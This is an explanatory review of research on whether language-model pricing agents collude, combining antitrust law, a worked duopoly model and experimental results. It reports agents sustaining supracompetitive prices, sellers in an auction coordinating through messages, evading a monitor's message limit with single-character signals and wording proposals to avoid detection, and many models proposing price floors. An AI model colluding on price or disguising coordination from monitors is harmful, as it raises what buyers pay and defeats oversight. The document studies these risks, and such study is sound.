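# Whether Legal Knowledge and Safety Training Stop Capable AI Models from Colluding on Price

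## What counts as collusion, in law and in a pricing experiment

Collusion is a strategy competing sellers use to raise their joint profit, usually by charging buyers more than competition would allow. For most of the history of competition law, colluders were people who met, telephoned or wrote to each other, but software now sets many prices. British Airways adopted algorithmic pricing in the 1970s, and Amazon and Walmart give retailers on their marketplaces free tools that reprice goods automatically, as Schwartz (2026) recounts in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*.

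Large language models are a recent addition to these tools. Here, a pricing agent is a language model that repeatedly sets a seller's prices without a human approving each one. Unlike older pricing software, such a model has been trained on a good deal of text about antitrust law. Developers also give it safety training, which comes after pre-training and is meant to make the model behave honestly and decline harmful or illegal acts. But a more capable model may also be a better strategist, and so better at keeping prices high. Whether legal knowledge and safety training keep a capable model from colluding depends partly on the definition of collusion, and lawyers and economists define it differently.

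### Agreements and parallel prices

In the United States, the central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts read all three terms as meaning, roughly, an agreement. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) quotes some of the courts' definitions, including "a meeting of minds" from a 1946 tobacco case and "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" from a 1984 case. Competitors that communicate and agree to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output have formed a cartel and are engaging in explicit collusion.

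The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, tells businesses that a price-fixing agreement can be written, verbal or inferred from conduct. Once a plain agreement is proved, the firms have no defence, and cannot argue that their prices were reasonable or that they needed the agreement to avoid ruinous competition. Individuals face up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $1 million, and companies face fines of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence.

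The same guidance allows parallel prices when each company sets its own independently. For example, a company may match discounts it sees in its competitors' advertisements, so long as it decides to do so alone. If all the petrol stations in a town raise their prices by the same amount on the same day, they may be reacting to the price of crude oil or to the prices on each other's signs. They risk breaking the law if their operators discussed the increase and settled on a common plan.

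Economists call the lawful version tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to each other's prices, without an agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993) as a process "not in itself unlawful" by which firms in a concentrated market in effect share monopoly power.

The law tolerates tacit collusion even though it might cost buyers as much as a cartel. Schwartz traces the argument for tolerating it to a 1962 article by Donald Turner. Turner argued that sellers in competitive markets also take their rivals' likely reactions into account, so a ban would leave firms unable to tell lawful pricing from unlawful. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that the harm is the same with or without an agreement. The courts sided with Turner, and Posner, by then a judge, wrote in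 2015 that treating tacit collusion as a Sherman Act violation was not the law and "probably shouldn't be". Stephen Breyer raised the problem of remedy in a 1988 opinion that Dorner quotes, asking how a court could order a firm to set its prices without regard to what its competitors will probably do.

Another reason for tolerance is the Court's view in *Brooke Group* that tacit coordination is very hard to achieve, because firms must rely on ambiguous signals that rivals can misread, especially when market conditions change. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, argue that the law's tolerance rests on this assumption and that the assumption does not hold for AI agents. They want regulators to test how such agents set prices before firms may use them. Testing would not answer Turner's worry about where to draw the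 line, but it weakens Breyer's, because although no court can make a manager ignore her rivals, a regulator could at least run the software in a simulated market and see what it charges.

European Union law makes a similar distinction, with slightly different boundaries. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", a looser category in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but don't conclude an agreement. Each firm may still adapt intelligently to what it sees its competitors do.

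Some American law covers conduct that involves no agreement. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair methods of competition, and the FTC has used it against Amazon over a tool named Project Nessie. According to the complaint, the tool predicted when other online stores would follow an Amazon price increase, raised the price in those cases, and kept it up if they followed. A federal court refused to dismiss the claim in September 2024. But Schwartz doubts that Section 5 would help much against pricing algorithms in general. He reads the case law as still treating some sign of anticompetitive intent as crucial, so the section would rarely apply if algorithms colluded tacitly and nobody could show that a human meant them to. A firm that tells its pricing agent to maximise profit and leaves it alone fits that description fairly well.

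California has recently made it easier for a plaintiff who sees only suspiciously similar prices to get past the first stage of a lawsuit. In federal court, *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007) requires a complaint about parallel conduct to supply some context that suggests a preceding agreement, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Supreme Court Decision Raises Standard for Pleading Conspiracy Cases*. California's AB 325, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust statute. CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025) carries the official digest. A complaint now suffices if its allegations make a conspiracy plausible, and the plaintiff need not allege "facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". In *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026), the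 law firm Morgan Lewis raises the question of whether this easier standard also governs Cartwright Act claims in federal court.

AB 325 also makes it unlawful to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce someone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. Both rules preserve the distinction between agreement and parallel pricing. Two shops that separately rent the same language model, without agreeing on anything or coercing anyone, do not violate these provisions merely because their prices end up high. A plaintiff whose complaint survives under the easier pleading standard still has to prove the conspiracy.

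Legality therefore depends mostly on how firms arrived at a price. A cartel is illegal even if it fails to raise prices, and a price close to the monopoly level can be legal. Pricing experiments instead start with the price itself.

### A market small enough to solve

The usual test market is a repeated Bertrand duopoly. Two sellers each choose a price, at the same time, and have enough stock to serve whoever comes. A formula works out what each one sells, the results go into the record that the sellers see, and the next round begins. Calvano and colleagues used this market in 2020 to study simple learning algorithms, Fish and colleagues adapted it for language models in 2024, and Riemer and colleagues use nearly the same version. Seller $i$ charges $p_i$ and sells $q_i$ units for a profit of $\pi_i$:

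$$q_i = \beta\,\frac{\exp\left((a_i-p_i)/\mu\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((a_j-p_j)/\mu\right)+\exp\left(a_0/\mu\right)}, \qquad \pi_i=(p_i-c)\,q_i$$

The fraction is the share of buyers who pick seller $i$, in a form that economists call logit demand. $a_i$ is the quality of the product (2 for both sellers), $a_0$ is the value of buying nothing (0), $c$ is the cost of one unit (1), and $\beta$ is a scale factor (100) that turns shares into units. The parameter $\mu$ (0.25) measures how different the two products seem to buyers. The smaller it is, the more buyers a seller loses by charging slightly more than its rival.

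Because the formula is known, we can solve for two benchmark prices. The competitive price is the one-shot Nash equilibrium price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. A seller that raises its price earns more on each unit but loses some buyers. The two effects balance when its margin, $p-c$, equals $\mu$ divided by the share of buyers who do not buy from it. With two identical sellers, the competitive price is 1.473. Each seller then serves 47.1% of buyers, so the margin is $0.25/0.529 = 0.473$.

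The monopoly price is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. The calculation is the same as before, except that a buyer who switches to the other seller no longer counts as lost. The margin therefore equals $\mu$ divided by the share of buyers who buy nothing. The resulting price is 1.925, at which 27.0% of buyers buy nothing and the margin is 0.25 divided by 0.270, or about 0.925. Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive.

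The price rises by 31% between the two benchmarks, and each seller's profit rises from 22.30 to 33.75. Buyers' surplus (what the goods are worth to them, less what they pay) falls from about 71.5 to 32.7. Under logit demand, this surplus is $\beta\mu$ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the formula. Buyers therefore lose about 38.8, while the two sellers together gain 22.9. The remaining 15.9 or so is lost because some sales no longer take place.

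Researchers usually report where a pair of agents landed as the profit gain, Δ, where $\pi$ is average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ is profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ is profit at the monopoly price:

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Δ is 0 when profit is at the competitive level and 1 when it is at the monopoly level. In one experiment, Riemer and colleagues had two copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, play 300 rounds with an instruction to maximise profit. They repeated this with 20 random seeds. The agents started from prices within 0.05 of the competitive price. Their average profit was 27.36, so Δ = (27.36 − 22.30)/(33.75 − 22.30), or about 0.44. Their average price was 1.669.

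Δ measures what sellers earn, which is not quite the same as what buyers pay, so a low Δ is good for buyers only if the price is also low. Two sellers who both held steady at 1.669 would have a Δ of about 0.63, and the observed figure is lower because the agents' prices varied. Δ is more misleading when sellers overshoot the most profitable price. If both charge 2.40, buyers pay 63% more than the competitive price, but so many decide not to buy that each seller earns only 20.1 and Δ is −0.19. Anyone looking only at Δ would mistake this for fierce competition.

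High prices are not proof of collusion either. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon each used an algorithm to set its price as a multiple of the other's, about 1.27 for one and 0.9983 for the other. Each full cycle raised both prices by about 27%, and Schwartz relates that a book about flies was listed for over 23 million dollars before anyone noticed. Neither seller was colluding in any useful sense. Two agents could also earn profits above the competitive level by both clumsily pricing too high, so Riemer and colleagues seem too quick to treat such profits as something that only collusion can achieve. Some definitions that Dorner reviews are stricter and require that sellers punish a rival who cuts its price, and that each seller knows about this punishment.

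A market like this is also simpler than a real one, which has uncertain demand, unequal costs and often more than two sellers. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge this. The simplicity makes it possible to compute Δ, which they note nobody can do for a real market because nobody knows the true demand function.

### How a high price lasts without an agreement

If both sellers charge 1.925, each could earn more today by undercutting the other. The most profitable undercut is a price of about 1.662, which would win that seller 62% of buyers.

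| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller, both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.30 |
| Each seller, both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.75 |
| A seller that undercuts a rival at 1.925 | 1.662 | 62.2 | 41.17 |
| The rival that stays at 1.925 | 1.925 | 21.7 | 20.08 |

In a single round, undercutting is more profitable, but in a repeated game the rival can respond. The simplest response is a version of what game theorists call a grim trigger, in which the rival reacts to any undercut by returning permanently to the competitive price of 1.473. The undercutter can then do no better than to charge 1.473 as well. It earns 41.17 in the round when it undercuts and 22.30 in every later round, when it could have kept earning 33.75 per round.

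Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how much the seller cares about later rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round, somewhere between 0 and 1. Staying at the high price pays if

$$\frac{33.75}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;41.17+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 22.30$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{41.17-33.75}{41.17-22.30}=\frac{7.42}{18.87}\approx 0.39$$

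This threshold is very low. A shop that reprices every week and discounts the future at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.998. Lower prices are even easier to sustain. For two sellers holding steady at 1.669, the threshold is roughly 0.15. The argument assumes that the sellers know of no final round. If they did, no threat of later punishment could deter undercutting in that round, so the threat would also fail in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

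The sellers in this calculation don't need to exchange messages or promises. Each only has to expect that a price cut will bring another price cut. The punishment looks just like competition. Dorner distinguishes punishment that costs the punisher money in the short run from punishment that is the selfish reply to a rival's cut, and notes that most fully competitive markets display the selfish kind. A return to 1.473 is the selfish kind, since 1.473 is the most profitable reply to a rival who charges the same. An investigator who saw one seller cut its price after the other did could therefore conclude very little from it.

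Because the incentive is so strong, the sellers' harder problem is reaching a high price in the first place. The game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a prisoner has only one way to cooperate, while the sellers have many supracompetitive prices to choose from and can't discuss which to pick. The Court had this difficulty in mind in *Brooke Group*. Coordinating is easier when sellers can see each other's prices and respond quickly. Schwartz cites a study which found that margins rose by an average of 9% after Chile required petrol stations to report their prices on a public website. Pricing agents can watch prices constantly and respond immediately, and a capable one may also guess what its rival is trying to do.

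### Words, agreements and prices

The claim that legal knowledge and safety training offset a model's growing skill at collusion could be about what the model says. The evidence would then be legal recognition and disclosure. Legal recognition means that the model states, unprompted or when asked, that a course of action is or may be illegal. Disclosure means that it tells its principal or a regulator, or records in a log, that it is coordinating prices.

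The claim could instead be about agreements, in which case the relevant measure is whether the model refuses to propose or join one with competitors. This measure is the closest to the Sherman Act. Refusal is valuable even if prices don't change, because it can keep the firm that deployed the model out of a criminal case.

The claim could instead be about prices. Legal knowledge and safety training would then offset a more capable model's skill only if buyers paid no more than they would with a weaker model in the same market. They would protect buyers completely only if the price fell to 1.473.

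A model that does well on one measure may do badly on another. If it joined a cartel and then undercut it, it would have agreed to collude without harming buyers. More worryingly, a model could explain the Sherman Act correctly and refuse every invitation to fix prices, yet keep charging 1.669, about 13% above the competitive price, because its rival responds to every price cut. That price may well be lawful, but buyers would still pay the extra 13%. Whether charging it would also be an alignment failure is a separate question.

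## Whether more capable models reach higher prices

Legal knowledge and safety training can offset the effect of capability on prices only if more capable models are better at keeping prices high. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models in the two-seller market solved above. Copies of the same model set both prices for 300 rounds, and each agent saw the previous round's prices and its own cumulative profit. Lee and Park prompted every agent to maximize long-run profit, and in half the runs they added a reminder that a lower price may attract the competitor's customers. They then ran eight of the nine models with three sellers.

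They report the profit gain Δ rather than average prices, and their two-seller figures seem to be on the wrong scale. Δ cannot exceed 1, since no pair of prices earns more than the monopoly profit, but some of their single rounds reach 1.161. Their appendix puts each seller's profit at 0.183 at the competitive price and 0.316 at the monopoly price. The correct values for this market are 0.223 and 0.3375 (the 22.30 and 33.75 given earlier, divided by 100). With the appendix's values, two sellers at the monopoly price would score 1.16, which matches the highest rounds in the data, and two sellers at the competitive price would score 0.30 instead of 0. The second column of figures below corrects for this. The three-seller benchmarks are close enough to need no correction.

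| Model | Δ, two sellers (reported) | Δ, two sellers (recalculated) | Δ, three sellers (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.7 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −1.3 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | −1.4 | not run |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −1.7 | −0.59 |
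| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.9 | −1.57 |

On the recalculated scale, the three proprietary models earn more than the competitive profit with two sellers, and the six open models earn less. With three sellers, Mistral 7B also earns slightly more. Lee and Park's sample price paths for three sellers suggest that the negative figures come mostly from prices being too low rather than too high. Qwen-2.5 32B settles at cost and Llama-3.1 8B sells below cost, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close to the monopoly price within 20 rounds.

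This is weak support for the premise because the two groups differ in too many ways at once. The proprietary models are newer, come from only two companies and have probably had more safety training. Results also vary widely around the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5's only three runs with three sellers and no reminder averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.69. The reminder alone moved Qwen-2.5 14B from about −0.1 to −1.3 in the two-seller market, which is more than the gap between that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when neither had the reminder.

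### Larger models and price leaders

Within the Qwen-2.5 family, profits didn't consistently rise with model size. Of the three models, which have 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the 14-billion model earned the most in both markets. The 32-billion model ran in a compressed form, which may have hurt its performance.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) paired models of different sizes. Their main agent was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its prompt included up to 100 rounds of history and an instruction to value each future round at 0.95 of the one before. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. Two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model took 195 rounds on average to meet that condition and settled at 1.80, which is 22%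 above the competitive price. When a 14-billion-parameter model replaced one of them, the pair took 458 rounds and settled at 1.775, or 21% above. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed.

A difference in size slowed the agents down without lowering prices much. This doesn't show that the larger model's skill produced the high price of 1.775, because Keppo and colleagues ran no market with two 14-billion-parameter models. Two small models might have reached that price without a larger one, since Riemer and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.669.

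Leading a market to higher prices is not clearly a sign of skill either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026; not the Lee of Lee and Park) ran markets of four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning set to the lowest level available, so the models compared are roughly similar in strength. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows the markets in which one model ran all four sellers, with buyers' surplus on a scale where 0 is the monopoly level and 1 is the competitive level.

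| Model running all four sellers | Average price | Δ | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |

Mixing models had no consistent effect. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a Δ of 0.92, the highest of any combination, but with one seller from each provider, Δ was 0.02 and the average price only 1.41. Gemini seemed to raise prices wherever it made up half the market, although none of the effects in the two-by-two markets was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

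Gemini's price leadership was fairly mechanical. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in every run, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped adjusting, so market prices stayed near the level they had reached. Against DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers held their price at 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. Round after round, DeepSeek's sellers earned more than Gemini's, by about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Accepting lower profits than a rival is not obviously the better strategy, but buyers pay the higher price either way.

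### The same model at different prices

Lee's experiment and Lee and Park's both tested Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and Park measured a Δ of 0.02 with three sellers and a plain profit prompt. Lee measured 0.79 with four sellers, although having more sellers should make coordination harder. The model was nominally the same, so something in the set-up made the difference. One possible cause is memory. Lee's agents saw the last 20 rounds of everyone's prices and a short plan they had written, while Lee and Park's saw only the latest prices and a running total of profit.

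Two 32-billion-parameter models also differed in a similar way. Keppo and colleagues' agent, a version of Qwen-2.5-32B with added reasoning training, settled at a price of 1.80, while Lee and Park's plain Qwen-2.5-32B lowered its price to cost. The difference may be due to the reasoning training, the longer history, or the instruction to value the future. Reasoning can't be strictly necessary for high prices, since Lee's Claude and Gemini agents kept prices high with almost no reasoning.

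In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what the agents could see and how they set prices. In one market, all buyers go to the cheaper seller, so the competitive price is close to cost. There, agents that saw a full record of past prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own results and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 rounds gradually lowered their prices towards the competitive level.

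To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to a market with differentiated products and changed one feature at a time. Asking the models for a probability distribution over prices instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history lowered them most. They ran each variant only five times and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain. But if the format of the price history can move the same class of model from one end of the scale to the other, a ranking of models in one set-up may not hold in another.

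### High prices that earn little

Weak models sometimes set high prices. In 14 of Lee's 20 runs with GPT-5-nano, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price. The agents' written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the others' prices. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit. Buyers in an average GPT-5-nano or Gemini market were worse off than they would have been under a perfect cartel.

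Tran and Yu (2026) report a more extreme case in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. With no special training, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, charged an average of about 7.40 for a product that costs 1 to make. It earned 13% of the competitive profit, and its price did not respond to its rival's. Tran and Yu also multiplied all the money amounts in the market by ten. A seller that understands its situation should then charge ten times as much. In six of seven prompted set-ups with open models, prices instead moved relative to the competitive and monopoly levels, so those models were partly choosing numbers that looked reasonable.

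A model's skill at adapting quickly to rivals can push prices down or up. Bichler and colleagues set the agents that saw only summaries against four standard learning algorithms for 2,000 rounds. The language model took 71 to 72% of the industry's profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that were slow to learn. In a single illustrative run, they set one of the agents with a full price record against a simple program that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. The agent started matching the program's price in round 3. Because a tie splits the buyers, the program kept making sales and raising its price, and by round 21 both sellers were at the highest price allowed.

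### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

Since a high price can come from strategy, habit or confusion, Tran and Yu look for the behaviour that would sustain a cartel. They copy a running market, including every agent's history and the random numbers that will affect its later answers. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price by 10% for one round. Both versions then continue, and any difference between them should come from the cut.

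Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original, a response of 1 per unit of the cut. A seller that cares only about current profit would follow about 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and the cut is not profitable over the following rounds. For the models they trained, they require that the cut lose money. As a check, they ran the test on simple learning programs of the kind Calvano and colleagues studied, which other researchers had already found to punish price cuts. These programs responded with 1.3 times the cut, and the cut lost money.

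They then trained Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards the actions that earned it more. What the model learned depended on its opponent. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge cost plus half a unit, about 1.50, whatever the other seller did. Training made it far better at earning money and lowered its price by about 80%.

The model learned to keep its price high against a program that always copied its last price, because the program matched every cut a round later. Two copies of the trained model, placed in a market together, both charged 2.00 and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, as members of a successful cartel might. But neither copy reacted when Tran and Yu forced the other to cut its price, and the cut increased the cutter's profit. The model had learned to avoid punishment for its own price cuts, but not to punish a rival's.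 All three training runs ended this way.

The last training opponent cheated by undercutting the monopoly price by 10 to 25% in about half of the rounds, and only an expensive price war would make it stop for ten rounds. The model never learned to wage one, but it did learn to match the cuts. In the run that Tran and Yu describe most fully, two copies again charged 2.00 and earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, so nobody could tell them from the previous pair by price or profit. These copies, however, matched a forced 10% cut in full, and the seller that cut first lost money.

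Tran and Yu repeated this training with nine random seeds. In seven runs, the copies kept prices well above the competitive level, and in the other two they undercut each other into a price war. In four of the nine runs, the copies both kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable, though only narrowly in two of them. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share with this enforcement is 14% to 79%. Even in those runs enforcement was weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Larger Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, did no better against the same cheater, with enforcement in one of five runs.

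The model didn't learn to respond to cheating with a price war because it hardly ever tried one. In roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, each run started a price war only 5 to 23 times, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters started one at most 1.5% of the time. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war during training, all four runs learned the strategy, but only one produced a pair that enforced high prices. At this scale, the obstacle seems to be a lack of exploration, and adding parameters didn't remove it.

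Among nine models that Tran and Yu prompted without training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01. They ran it at high reasoning effort with the prompts and memory files of Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), whose agents had reached supracompetitive prices without instructions to collude. GPT-5.2's response is the best evidence here that a stronger model has a strategic skill that weaker ones lack. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. The forced cuts also lasted only one round, so the test could not detect a model that punishes only persistent undercutting.

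Researchers disagree about how much enforcement matters. Tran and Yu treat it as the definition of collusion. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produced them, and that nobody can verify how human executives coordinate either. Keppo and colleagues are right about what buyers pay, because both trained pairs charged 2.00. But it is hard to tell whether *ability* raises prices without testing for enforcement. Testing for it also helps predict whether a newcomer can take customers by undercutting the pair, which is possible if the two sellers never respond but harder if they soon cut their own prices as punishment.

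### What counts as capability

"More capable" can mean several things, and the conclusion depends on which is meant. The number of parameters is the easiest measure to compare, but it has the weakest relation to price. It does not predict price within the Qwen-2.5 family, and Riemer and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model charged more than Lee and Park's 32-billion-parameter one, though in a different set-up.

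Release date fits the results a little better. Lee and Park's proprietary models came out in 2025 and their open models in 2024, and the newer group earned more. But the two groups also differed in provider and training, so the effect of release date can't be isolated in that sample. Lee's four models were all on sale in September 2026, yet their Δ ranged from −0.15 to 0.79.

General benchmark scores would probably divide the models in roughly the same way, with the proprietary models on top. But Lee and Park don't compare these scores with profits, and the relation looks unreliable among the lower-scoring models. Qwen-2.5 32B generally scores higher than the 14-billion-parameter version on standard tests, but it did worse in both markets.

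In a test closer to the task, the researcher makes the model a monopolist and checks whether it finds the most profitable price. Keppo and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model came within 1% of that price from experience alone, without seeing the demand formula. Two copies of it then settled at 1.80 when prompted to value the future, and at the competitive price of 1.47 when told that only the current round counted. The model could evidently find a profitable high price, but whether it kept its price high against a rival depended on its instructions.

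This test can rule out the explanation that a seller charges 2.62 because it has lost track of its profits. It can't yet show that models that are better at setting monopoly prices collude more. That would require running models of different strength alone and then against copies of themselves, with the same prompt and price history. For now, the evidence fits a threshold better than a steady rise in price with capability. A model has to be competent enough to find a profitable high price, and some fairly small models already are.

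## Whether models refuse a cartel when they can talk to rivals

To collude, two agents that see only each other's prices have to find a high price that both will keep to. If they can exchange messages, one can propose that price. But an agreement reached that way is illegal, and a model can recognise the proposal as price-fixing and refuse it. Legal knowledge is therefore most likely to make a difference when agents can exchange messages.

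### An auction with a message channel

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran an early test in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. They used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from the first half of 2025 and are now several generations old. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded in a simulated metals auction. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every seller could offer one lot at a price it chose (its ask), and every buyer could bid for one. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the average of their two prices.

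Agrawal and colleagues instructed each seller to make the most profit for its company by the end of the last round. In the basic version, a seller could also send the other four one message per round. The prompt didn't suggest what to write, although the researchers expected capable models to take the channel itself as a hint. They ran ten sessions with the channel and ten without, using GPT-4.1 for all the agents.

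The sellers used the channel to coordinate. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's private reasoning, but not its messages, and rated from 1 to 4 how much the seller was trying to coordinate. In sessions with messages, the ratings were clearly higher, and asks stayed above $90 on average and moved closer together. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than $90 after about ten rounds. All the sellers knew which round was the last, so the threat of later punishment should not have influenced them, but those with a channel still coordinated.

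The effect on what buyers paid is less certain. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The sellers who could talk earned less, about $451 in total against $613. Dividing total profit by the profit on an average lot suggests that they sold about 43 lots out of a possible 150, compared with 79 without messages. If so, buyers lost more from trades that didn't happen than from the higher price. These counts are rough because they treat every lot as sold at the average price, and the profit figure for the sessions without messages could plausibly be anywhere from $385 to $919.

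The benchmark is also doubtful. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it lies halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with five lots for sale and five buyers who each want one, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market. An average above $90 means that the sellers took more than half the gain from trade on average, which they could have done by bargaining hard without colluding.

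Agrawal and colleagues then compared the two models as sellers. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing to lower their asks to trade. Trade prices averaged $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers and $88.63 with Claude sellers, again with overlapping intervals. With a group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers, the average was $89.37. The two models were released within months of each other and neither was clearly more capable, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of capability. It also doesn't measure refusal, since a seller may cut its ask to win a buyer without ever having objected to the cartel.

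### A regulator's warning and a CEO's threat

In further sessions, the prompt warned GPT-4.1 sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of any seller it found colluding. Another model scored the messages for collusion each round. Once it gave the highest possible score, all sellers could send only messages of five characters or fewer for the rest of the session.

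The warning alone did not stop the sellers. They first discussed their pricing plans openly and soon triggered the restriction. Some then sent single characters, such as a downward arrow, which the others could read as a proposal to lower asks. One seller planned a message that would sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". It evidently used its knowledge of price-fixing to decide how the message should look.

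Oversight still helped buyers by lowering the average trade price from $90.52 to $86.24, and the intervals for these two figures don't overlap. The warning and the restriction were applied together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but the sellers' early messages suggest that the restriction caused much of the drop.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested a message in which the company's CEO threatened to decommission the seller if it did not keep healthy profit margins. The table gives results for all GPT-4.1 sessions, with lots sold estimated as before.

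| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and CEO's threat | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and CEO's threat | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

With the threat in the prompt, oversight made almost no difference to the price. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the sellers put the pressure to earn ahead of the risk of getting caught. But the CEO also told the sellers that management was tracking the average price of each seller's closed trades. This would give even a seller acting alone good reason to turn down low bids, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that it may explain part of the result. A high price in these sessions is therefore weaker evidence of a cartel than the sellers' messages to each other.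 Oversight may also affect other models differently, as Anto and Vazquez found with a two-seller pricing market in *Oversight is Not Compliance*.

### Which models propose price floors

A bidding simulation with thirteen models released in 2025 allows a broader comparison. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message anyone through a chat service. The prompt didn't mention coordination. It told each agent that its only goal was to maximise its profit, that it was purely an execution algorithm, and that another system handled risk checks. That wording may well have lowered the rate of refusal, since it implies that the agent isn't responsible for compliance.

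Models from every major developer, acting as sellers, proposed minimum prices or took turns winning trades. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored the conduct for illegality out of 10. The next table shows the share of games that scored 7 or more for the three developers with both a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a non-reasoning model.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
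|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3: 19% | Grok 3 Mini: 30%; Grok 4: 75% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3: 26% | DeepSeek R1: 71% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 23% | o3: 51%; o4-mini: 62% |

The remaining models were Qwen-3 235B at 57%, Mistral Medium 3 at 47%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39%, and, with reasoning off, Claude Opus 4 at 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 32%. In all three families, the reasoning models had the higher rates, the opposite of what we would expect if legal knowledge grew with capability and led to refusal. But capability alone doesn't explain the pattern, since o3 scored lower than o4-mini even though it is generally the stronger of OpenAI's two reasoning models.

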